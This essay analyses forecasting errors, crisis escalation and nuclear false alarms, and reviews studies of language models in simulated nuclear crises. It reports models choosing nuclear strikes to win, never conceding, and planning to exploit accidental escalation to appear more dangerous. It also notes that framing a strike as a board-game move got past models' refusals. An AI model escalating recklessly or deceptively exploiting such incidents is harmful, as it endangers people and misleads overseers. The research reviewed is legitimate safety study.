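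Models may also follow the consensus that people give them. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current betting price for many questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared the benchmark's own basic models with and without this price. On a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.93. These are not the best systems, and a sensible forecaster should use a good price. But if staff put their own estimate into the prompt, it may influence the model in the same way. The model's answer will then be about as accurate as their estimate, so it will mislead them when they most need someone to disagree.

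*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research in which models usually revised their forecasts too little after receiving new information. An analyst who fed Siman-Tov's warnings to such a model one at a time might have seen its forecast barely change.

If a model correctly estimates a 2 per cent chance of invasion this month, an officer who already believes in deterrence may still take that as agreement. But at 2 per cent, a precaution that would prevent the damage is worth taking if that damage would be more than 50 times as great as the burden of the precaution. Putting a few more companies on the border might pass that test, while calling up the whole reserve might not. If the model gives only the probability, the officer has to make this comparison.

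### Why copies of a model are not independent dissenters

A staff that runs the same model ten times, or tells one copy to argue against the rest, may not get an independent second opinion. The copies were trained on the same text in the same way and are given the same reports. Randomness in how they generate text makes their answers differ somewhat, but they are likely to share any errors that came from training.

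A panel of *n* equally accurate forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of *r* is worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent forecasters. With *r* = 0.62, ten forecasters are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred are worth only about 1.6.

Li and colleagues measured the figure of 0.62 between their six models, using events that happened after training. They compared the sizes of the models' errors, which also rise together when a question is hard for all of them, so 0.62 probably overstates how often different models make the same mistake. But copies of a single model should be more alike than six different models. The formula also covers only averages, so it can't predict whether any copy will produce an explanation that everyone else has missed.

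Giving copies of a model different characters doesn't seem to stop them from sharing errors. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports little or no gain from this in small, informal tests, while combining models from different companies works better. A copy instructed to dissent can still be useful if it lists facts that an officer can check. The officer should judge those facts and ignore how many copies agree, since they can all make the same mistake.

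### What carries over from people to models

Models are overconfident too, but their overconfidence is easier to correct than people's. If a model's 90 per cent forecasts come true only 75 per cent of the time, a program can report 75 per cent instead. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a correction of this kind improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, and software applies it every time. But the correction requires a long record of similar forecasts. Armed forces can build one for questions such as whether a convoy will arrive on time. Surprise attacks are too rare for anyone to check whether those a model gives a 2 per cent chance happen 2 per cent of the time. Models also misread opponents in simulated crises, which is another reason to distrust such estimates.

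The unchallenged assumption carries over to the use of AI mainly through the people and the organisation that decide what to ask, which reports the model receives and what to do with the answer. Software could have helped with part of the 2023 failure by comparing reports of Hamas's training with the captured plan and sending the match to several levels of command at once, including Halevi. But it would also have found the officers' assessment that the plan was unrealistic, and a system trained to give weight to expert judgment might have ranked the match low.

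V wrote unprompted about the possibility that Hamas was rehearsing an invasion. An army that wants a model to do the same has to instruct it to look for evidence against the army's assumptions, and someone senior has to read what it finds.

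## Escalation in crises between states

The Israeli officers of 1973 and 2023 misjudged an enemy that had already decided to attack. In many crises, neither government has decided on war, and each tries to guess what the other will do. A wrong guess can change the outcome because the other side responds to it, and both governments may end up in a war that neither wanted.

### Jervis's spiral and Schelling's commitment

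Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, described one route to war in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). A state strengthens its army because it fears its neighbour. The neighbour can see the new divisions but not the motive, so it strengthens its own army. The first state knows it meant no harm and assumes the neighbour knows this too, so it concludes that the neighbour must be planning an attack.

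Small errors are enough to drive this spiral. Suppose each government only wants to match the other's last step but perceives that step as 20 per cent larger than it was. A first step of size 10 leads to a reply of 12, which leads to a reply of 14.4, and the tenth reply is about 62 (10 × 1.2¹⁰). If each government instead perceived the steps as 20 per cent smaller, the tenth reply would be about 1.

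Jervis thought only some conflicts were spirals. If the opponent wants conquest, reassurance invites more demands, and firmness works better. Leaders have to judge whether an opponent wants conquest or security, which is hard because troops near a border look much the same in both cases.

The economist Thomas Schelling asked how a state can make a threat believable when carrying it out would hurt the state itself. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), he answered that it can give up the option of backing down. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has less reason to press it. A government can make backing down harder by publicly staking its reputation on standing firm. In a nuclear crisis, leaders can also take steps that raise the risk of a war that neither side fully controls, and hope that the other side gives way first.

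The risk of war a leader might accept depends on how harmful yielding seems compared with war. Suppose the harm from yielding is *L*, the harm from war is *W*, and standing firm does no harm if war doesn't follow. Standing firm looks better as long as the chance of war is below *L* / *W*. If *L* is 1 and *W* is 100, the limit is 1 per cent. If the leader comes to believe that *L* is 50, the limit rises to 50 per cent. A public pledge, a watching ally or a final deadline can each have this effect. Commitment is most dangerous when both sides commit themselves, or when one side doesn't notice that the other has.

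### What leaders misread in July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary decided to crush Serbia, and Germany promised its support. On 23 July Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept a list of demands. Serbia accepted most of them, but Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July.

German leaders hoped that Russia would stand aside, as it had in an earlier Balkan crisis, and that Britain would stay neutral. Russian ministers saw mobilisation as a precaution that might deter Austria-Hungary, and their army could wait behind the frontier for weeks. Germany could not wait, because it planned to defeat France before the slow Russian army was ready, and each day of Russian mobilisation left it less time to do so. On 31 July Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising, and it declared war on Russia the next day.

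The deadlines left other governments little time to mediate and led each side to treat the other's precautions as an emergency. When Kaiser Wilhelm read Serbia's reply on 28 July, he thought there was no longer a reason for war, and he proposed a compromise in which Austria-Hungary would occupy Belgrade and then negotiate. His chancellor passed the proposal to Vienna late and in a weaker form.

Historians still disagree about whether 1914 was a spiral. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that German leaders had been willing to start a European war. If he was right, reassuring them would not have been enough to prevent war. The misjudgment of Britain and the rigid timetables matter whether or not he was right.

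### What made concession possible in October 1962

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. A month earlier, American intelligence had judged such a move unlikely. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had expected to finish the sites in secret and only then reveal them to Kennedy. The Americans also badly underestimated the number of Soviet troops on the island, and didn't know that those troops had tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on a battlefield.

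When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, many of Kennedy's advisers first favoured air strikes. Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days, which gave them time to argue and change their minds. He then announced a naval blockade, which showed resolve but gave Khrushchev a chance to turn his ships around. Several participants later said they would probably have chosen to bomb if they had been forced to decide in the first day or two.

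On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had earlier agreed to bomb a missile site if that happened, but Kennedy held back, and so avoided retaliating for an attack that Moscow had not authorized. That day the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 also came close to using a nuclear torpedo.

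Khrushchev had by then demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Most of Kennedy's advisers opposed a trade, but recordings show Kennedy arguing that it would seem fair to most people. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove the missiles within months if Moscow kept this secret. In public, the United States promised only that it would not invade Cuba. Khrushchev accepted the next day.

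Secrecy reduced what a leader would lose by yielding, the *L* in the formula above. Kennedy could make a concession without his allies and voters knowing, and Khrushchev could present the promise not to invade as a success. This crisis also had a deadline, because Robert Kennedy had asked for an answer by the next day, but he made an offer with it. Two cases are not enough to show which of these differences mattered most, and leaders in 1962 also feared nuclear war, which was not possible in 1914.

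### Human players in nuclear wargames

Nuclear crises are rare, so researchers also study games in which officials play the leaders. Schelling helped run games about Berlin for American officials in 1961, and the organisers found it hard to get the players to start a war. In a 2018 article, the political scientist Reid Pauly examined records of American Cold War games and found that experienced players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons.

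One exception is the Pentagon's 1983 Proud Prophet game, which ended in a nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of simulated deaths, according to the strategist Paul Bracken. Ordinary people can also be more willing than officials to use nuclear weapons. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a majority of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike on an Iranian city to avoid an invasion that would kill many American soldiers.

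How often people use nuclear weapons in wargames depends on who plays, what is at stake and which other options the organisers provide, so there is no single human rate to compare with that of AI models. A fair comparison would have people and models play the same game.

### The first tests of language models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as the leaders of invented nations, while another model described the consequences of their actions. All five models escalated at first, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts Rivera's design to simulate plausible future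 conflict zones and measure legal risk and moral harm.

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues had national-security experts and language models play the same game, a crisis between the United States and China. Most such studies don't compare models with people. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models in this one were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, say more cautiously that the models' answers can be more aggressive and that the answers change with the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons. The models in both 2024 studies are long out of date.

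### How Payne's 21 games worked

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published his study in February 2026. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play games in pairs, with each player leading one of two invented nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. The states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state, Alpha, had more nuclear weapons and a cautious president, while the other, Beta, had a larger army and an unpredictable premier.

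Payne gave the models 30 possible actions, adapted from an "escalation ladder" that the American strategist Herman Kahn devised in the 1960s. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers Payne used to score them.

| Type of action | Options | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | 8 | −95 to −5 | Withdraw from forward outposts |
| Return to the starting position | 1 | 0 | Move all forces back to where they were before the crisis |
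| Non-nuclear pressure and war | 11 | 3 to 100 | Sanctions, or a full-scale assault |
| Nuclear threats and first use | 5 | 125 to 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Several tactical strikes, or a threat to destroy cities |
| All-out nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | Attack on the capital and population centres |

On each turn, a model first assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgment, then forecast the opponent's next action. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both models chose at the same time. The side with the higher-scoring action usually gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a lead of 5 points won the game.

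Payne also included random accidents. When a side chose a nuclear threat or anything higher, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would raise the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games.

### Nuclear use, nuclear threats and accidents

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
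|---|---|---|---|
| Reached 450 or more, which Payne calls tactical use | 86% of games | 79% | 64% |
| Reached 850 or more, threats to destroy cities or worse | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins against other models, no set deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Press reports used the figure of 95 per cent for two different results. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied it to nuclear signalling and threats, while Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) applied it to the use of nuclear weapons. Payne gives 95 per cent for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and also for games with tactical nuclear use.

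The figure is more reliable as a measure of mutual signalling than of nuclear use, because Payne counts every action that scores 450 or more as tactical use, although the actions at 850 and 950 are only threats. He also mentions three times when a side threatened a strategic strike, meaning one on the enemy's cities or homeland, before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If no weapon went off later in those games, nuclear weapons may have been used in as few as 17 of the 21 games, which would still be a very high number. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* counts 20 games with at least one detonation, which is an upper limit.

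All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario that stated that whoever hesitated faced annihilation. GPT-5.2 never chose it, although Payne says in some footnotes that it did. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950), and in another it chose several tactical strikes (725), limited to military targets away from cities. The accident rule raised both choices to all-out war (1,000).

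*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum essay, takes its ironic title from these counts and argues that the accident rule influenced the headlines. The criticism is fair, because all-out war is only three steps above 725 on Payne's ladder, so an accident at 725 can turn a few battlefield strikes into an attack on the enemy's capital. Real accidents and unauthorised launches are possible, but they don't have to follow the order of the ladder.

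In 21 games, the models never made any of the eight available concessions, even as a symbolic gesture when they were losing. Losing models sometimes used less force, but the mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, in about 7 per cent of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25 per cent of the time.

### GPT-5.2 under a deadline

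GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between the two types of game. Without a deadline, it reached 450 in 17 per cent of its games, and its median highest score was 175, which stands for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it reached 450 in every game, and the median rose to 900. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn, so it used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. It noted in its written reasoning that it had no later turn in which to recover.

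Claude's level of force hardly changed, but it lost all three deadline games against GPT-5.2. In one, Claude had nearly won with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities, and the territory Claude lost decided the game.

Payne suggests that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but did not forbid it, so the prospect of certain defeat could overcome the reluctance. He can't check this, because OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training.

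The deadline may not have caused the change. The games with deadlines also had different stories, including an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. The mineral contest is the clearest case because the state's survival was not at stake, but GPT-5.2 played only two such games, and they were winner-take-all. Running the same story many times with and without a deadline would show whether the deadline caused the change.

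### Recommending an action instead of leading a state

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend actions to real countries. Their benchmark has 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, each model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers shuffled the options and asked every question five times.

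Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers with either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for the Chinese model GLM. Picking at random would have given 40 per cent, because two of the five options were nuclear. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model (58 per cent), but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9 per cent).

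The models' answers often changed when a question was repeated. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model gave nuclear answers in some runs and non-nuclear answers in others. DeepSeek did so on 42 per cent. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might add a nuclear threat to the advice or remove one.

The models also gave a larger share of nuclear answers when they advised North Korea (31 per cent, averaged across models) than when they advised the United States (10 per cent). This difference may not be a bias, since states have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited them.

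In some versions of the questions, the researchers added that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change significantly for the other five models. GPT-5.2's behavior changed drastically in Payne's deadline games, but here a threat to survival barely changed its answers. This suggests that the deadline or the rules for winning had more effect than the alarming language, although the two studies differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion.

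### Changing the language of the prompt

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether a model's advice depends on the language used. Nine models advised Alpha, a state with nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which had none and could not retaliate. Touchent told each model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. Alpha was far behind, level, or so far ahead that it would win without a nuclear strike. Each model answered 30 times per situation in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

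| Launches, English / Japanese | Alpha behind | Level | Alpha ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Japanese reduced launches only in models that sometimes held back in English. The four models not in the table launched in most cases in every language. Other languages could make a model launch more often. With Alpha ahead, Gemini Pro launched in 53 per cent of the English runs but in all of the French and Portuguese runs.

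Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, with Alpha ahead. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. It launched 80 per cent of the time when the prompt was in Japanese and the reasoning in English. The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. Touchent suggests that Sonnet may have launched less often when reasoning in Japanese because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on victims, and Sonnet did write more often about moral consequences in Japanese. His explanation is plausible but unproven, because he could not examine the training data. Claude also translated the prompts, which may have introduced differences.

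An instruction about language changed Sonnet's launch rate even in the English runs. Without the instruction, Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of those runs. When Touchent added a sentence telling it to do all its analysis in English, which it presumably would have done anyway, the rate rose to 93 per cent.

### From a game to a real crisis

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies from 2026, and its results differ too much for a single figure to describe how willing it is to use nuclear weapons. It launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs, reached Payne's threshold for tactical use in 64 per cent of its games, and recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues.

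The designs explain much of the difference. In Touchent's contest, launching guaranteed victory and carried no penalty. In Payne's games, the side that used more force usually gained territory, so a side that made a concession lost territory unless its opponent made one too. All-out war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, and a side that struck alone could win. In terms of the formula from the start of this section, both researchers set a low penalty for war and a high one for defeat. Human players might also have escalated under the same rules, but nobody tested any.

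Payne's rules also left little room for a deal like Kennedy's. Each side learned the other's announced intention only after both had acted. Either side could withdraw, but the ladder had no option to withdraw in exchange for the other's withdrawal, and the models had no private channel. Some prompts warned that backing down would make allies defect. The absence of concessions is still striking, because even a winning model could have offered a symbolic one, but the rules are at least partly responsible.

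Presenting a decision as a game can change a model's answer. Touchent framed the decision as a move in a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model advising a real headquarters might also refuse. But staff often prepare by running wargames, where a model might give advice that it would refuse to give in a crisis.

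An adviser also has less power than a leader. A president can reject a recommendation, ask for another or consult someone who disagrees. Payne's models carried out their own choices and faced the consequences on the next turn, so a low rate of nuclear use per decision could add up over a game. If a model chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time, independently on each of 16 turns, it would do so at least once in 28 per cent of games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Real decisions in a crisis aren't independent, but researchers can't detect any such cumulative risk by asking a model a single question.

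War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says Payne's paper is more carefully qualified than most headlines about it. Payne says that 21 games are too few to make all his findings statistically secure. The three studies can't show how likely a model is to recommend nuclear war in a real crisis. But they give governments good reason not to rely on one reassuring test, because a deadline, a different language or an extra sentence may change the result.

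### Human patterns in the models' choices

The models in Payne's games misread one another. GPT-5.2 tended to expect less force than its opponents used. When Claude repeatedly did more than it had announced, GPT-5.2 blamed poor self-control and missed that the tactic was deliberate. Gemini once noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but it still predicted another empty threat, and all-out war followed. German leaders made a similar mistake in 1914 when they hoped, despite warnings, that Britain would stay neutral.

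Claude explicitly described Jervis's spiral. In one game it recognised the danger and reduced its level of force. In another it wrote that both sides were in an extremely dangerous spiral, but still chose several nuclear strikes because it thought rivals around the world would otherwise see it as weak. Recognising the spiral therefore did not reliably stop Claude from escalating. Governments have also fought to protect their reputations, although the models had been told in their prompts that others were watching.

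Payne treats such reasoning as support for theorists like Schelling and Jervis. That support is weak, because the models were probably trained on the same theories and on decades of Cold War writing. Their output about credibility may repeat what strategists write rather than show how states behave. Gemini's unpredictability may also come partly from its instructions, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Payne replies that each model's style stayed the same whichever side it played, which partly answers this objection.

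The models lacked the human reluctance to use a nuclear weapon first, but most of them would not destroy cities. Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also warns that human restraint may look stronger than it is, because there have been few nuclear crises and none ended in nuclear use. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested hardly ever recommended using a weapon, which is closer to human restraint.

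Some models also handled accidents differently from Kennedy. When an action went further than a model intended, it could have disclosed this publicly, but some models planned to use the accident to look more dangerous. Kennedy waited before responding to the attack on the U-2, even though he had no proof that it was unauthorised.

Models may be more willing to compromise outside Payne's rules. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed options and write their own, 12 of 64 answers about escalation did so. The models often combined options or added conditions, for example diplomacy backed by pressure. On arms control, all 14 answers that rejected the list proposed conditional cooperation. The numbers are small, but models seem able to propose a bargain if the question leaves room for one. In 1962 the trade over Turkey was available because Khrushchev had asked for it and Kennedy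 kept returning to it against his advisers' wishes. Staff who ask a model only to rank military options probably won't get such a proposal, so they should also ask what each side could give up, and whether it could do so in private.

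## False alarms and the people who doubted them

Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to revise their first judgments. Officers who receive a warning of nuclear attack may have only minutes, and the warning may be false. Declassified papers and witnesses' accounts show fairly well what happened in four such false alarms, but popular versions of all four go beyond the evidence.

### B-59, 27 October 1962

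In October 1962 the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. American ships dropped practice depth charges to signal the submarines to surface. One submarine, B-59, came up on the night of 27 October because its batteries had run out. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade.

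Arkhipov described the scene at a Moscow conference in 1997. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents, published his talk in English. He said aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the tower with searchlights on and fired more than 300 shells. The light blinded Savitsky, who "could not even understand what was happening".

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. According to Arkhipov, the confusion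 lasted a couple of minutes. No instrument on board could show what the Americans intended, so the only way to check was to look again from the tower.

*How 1 Russian Submarine During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, in The National Interest, gives the popular version, in which Savitsky ordered a launch, the rules required the officers to agree unanimously, and Arkhipov refused. The Archive describes no such vote. Several crew members confirmed the call for the torpedo, but none of them saw the exchange on the tower, and Ketov wasn't aboard. Arkhipov saw it, but he was defending the navy's reputation and never mentioned his own part or the possible use of the torpedo.

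In 2002 the Archive's director, Thomas Blanton, offered reporters the "sound bite" that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Arkhipov probably stopped a dive that could have ended in a nuclear attack, though nobody knows whether Savitsky would have carried it out.

### The simulated attack of November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, watches for missile attacks. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars later track the missiles in flight. During the Cold War, NORAD sent its analysis to the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles.

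On 9 November 1979, test data on a live system made screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon show a mass Soviet attack. The data stayed on the system for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to declare that no attack was under way, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him on board.

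PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. Relations with Moscow were also calm enough to make a surprise attack seem unlikely. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false, though they had an interest in saying so.

The false alarm occurred while staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow appeared on the live displays. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual story, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that story. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure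 in four months of tests. He didn't know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Many accounts also say that a phone call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning with news of some 250 missiles, and that a second call raised the number to 2,200. He was a minute from calling President Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The story comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, who heard it from Brzezinski. The Archive dated the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places them on 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, because that alarm happened at about three in the morning.

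### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to test the lines. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a failing component replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the night of 3 June from declassified records. The records give conflicting times for some events.

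| Time | False display | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC sees 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | Within two minutes, SAC sends bomber crews to start their engines |
| 2:28 | SAC's display clears at about this time | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything; crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 2:31 | SAC sees 2,020 land-based missiles | Crews remain in their aircraft |
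| 2:37 | The Pentagon sees 200 submarine-launched missiles, then 220 land-based ones that have "already impacted" | At 2:39 the duty officer opens a conference between the command posts |
| 2:49 | Unclear | The duty officer calls a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people |
| 2:51 | Unclear | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | Unclear | NORAD formally declares that there is no attack; SAC ends its alert at 2:58 |

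According to Senators Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), officers at every command post doubted the displays within minutes because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the numbers differed between command posts. The alert still lasted 33 minutes, slightly longer than a Soviet land-based missile would have taken to arrive. Podvig sees no good reason for opening a conference 11 minutes after NORAD's first all-clear, let alone for calling in more senior people.

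On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, and the false missile warnings returned. A program installed to catch the error missed it. SAC sent its crews to start their engines a second time and kept them on alert for 17 minutes.

The false alarms are usually blamed on a faulty 46-cent chip, an explanation that is probably right but incomplete. Podvig notes that random 2s in the missile counts don't explain why one display showed 6 missiles on 6 June, or why another had shown 9,000 on 28 May. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, also told Carter that tests had not made the circuit fail again.

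Senators Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to nuclear war, but in 1985 the congressional auditors at GAO testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators' claim about war is better supported, since no bomber even taxied and only the president could order an attack.

### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Satellites signalled an American missile launch and then four more. A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, but Petrov had to report within minutes. He told his superiors that the alarm was false.

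Petrov had been trained to expect an attack with hundreds of missiles. He had also worked on the satellite warning system's software and knew the system well. It had entered service in late 1982, before it was fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Ground radars showed nothing, but this was weak evidence at first because real missiles would not have come into their view for several minutes. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

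Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) repeats Petrov's later claim that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. But the computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically. Petrov showed courage in telling his superiors not to believe this one.

Petrov could not launch anything himself, and at least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm. Podvig argues that Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, so the alarm alone would not have led to a launch. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought leaders who were told of an attack and had a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Podvig's view fits what is known of Soviet plans, but frightened leaders might not have followed them.

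### Choosing an alarm threshold

How sure should leaders be before they act on a warning? The rule has the same form as the one for a soldier deciding whether to fire. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, C(false) the cost of acting on a false alarm and C(miss) the cost of ignoring a real attack, acting is justified only if

*p* > C(false) / (C(false) + C(miss))

If a false launch is 99 times as bad as a missed attack, the threshold for launching is 99 / (99 + 1), or 99 per cent. Missing an attack seems far worse to leaders who fear a disarming first strike, which would destroy their weapons before they could use them. If they think it is a third as bad as launching by mistake, the threshold falls to 75 per cent (99 / (99 + 33)). If they think the two are equally bad, it falls to 50 per cent.

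In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that they would miss the signs of a coming nuclear attack. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike. An agency under that order will tolerate many false alarms.

A false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis. An attack is more likely then, so people have more reason to believe a warning, and waiting seems riskier, so they need less certainty before acting. Suppose the same faulty display would raise the estimated probability of attack to 2 per cent in a quiet month but to 60 per cent in a crisis. If the probability at which leaders would launch also fell from 99 per cent in the quiet month to 50 per cent in the crisis, they would dismiss the display in the first case and launch in the second.

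Smaller precautions are justified at much lower probabilities of attack. SAC lost little by starting its bombers' engines needlessly, but could lose the bombers by waiting. If losing them was 999 times as bad as a needless start, a 0.1 per cent chance of attack was enough to justify starting the engines. But this calculation leaves out the other side's reaction. In 1980 journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with their own. An unnamed defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

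The satellites' designers also had to choose a threshold, and they set it low to avoid missing launches. In the 18 months to June 1980, the command posts held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. Real attacks are so rare that nearly all such warnings will be false. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause people to ignore a real warning.

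Governments can make leaders less quick to launch by making it safer to wait. If enough missiles would survive on submarines, leaders don't need to launch on a warning. The Soviet Perimeter system of the 1980s may have had a similar effect. If nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a bunker could order retaliation through a largely automatic system. Leaders who trusted Perimeter therefore had less reason to launch early, but Blair worried that it left so much to automation and so few people.

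### Are such accidents normal?

The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 both began with checks meant to make the system more reliable. In 1979 staff were testing a computer, and in 1980 the message with the zeros was a check on the lines. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems that are complex and tightly coupled. Parts of a complex system can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and in a tightly coupled system each step follows the last too quickly for people to intervene. Extra safety devices can add to the danger, because they too can interact with other parts.

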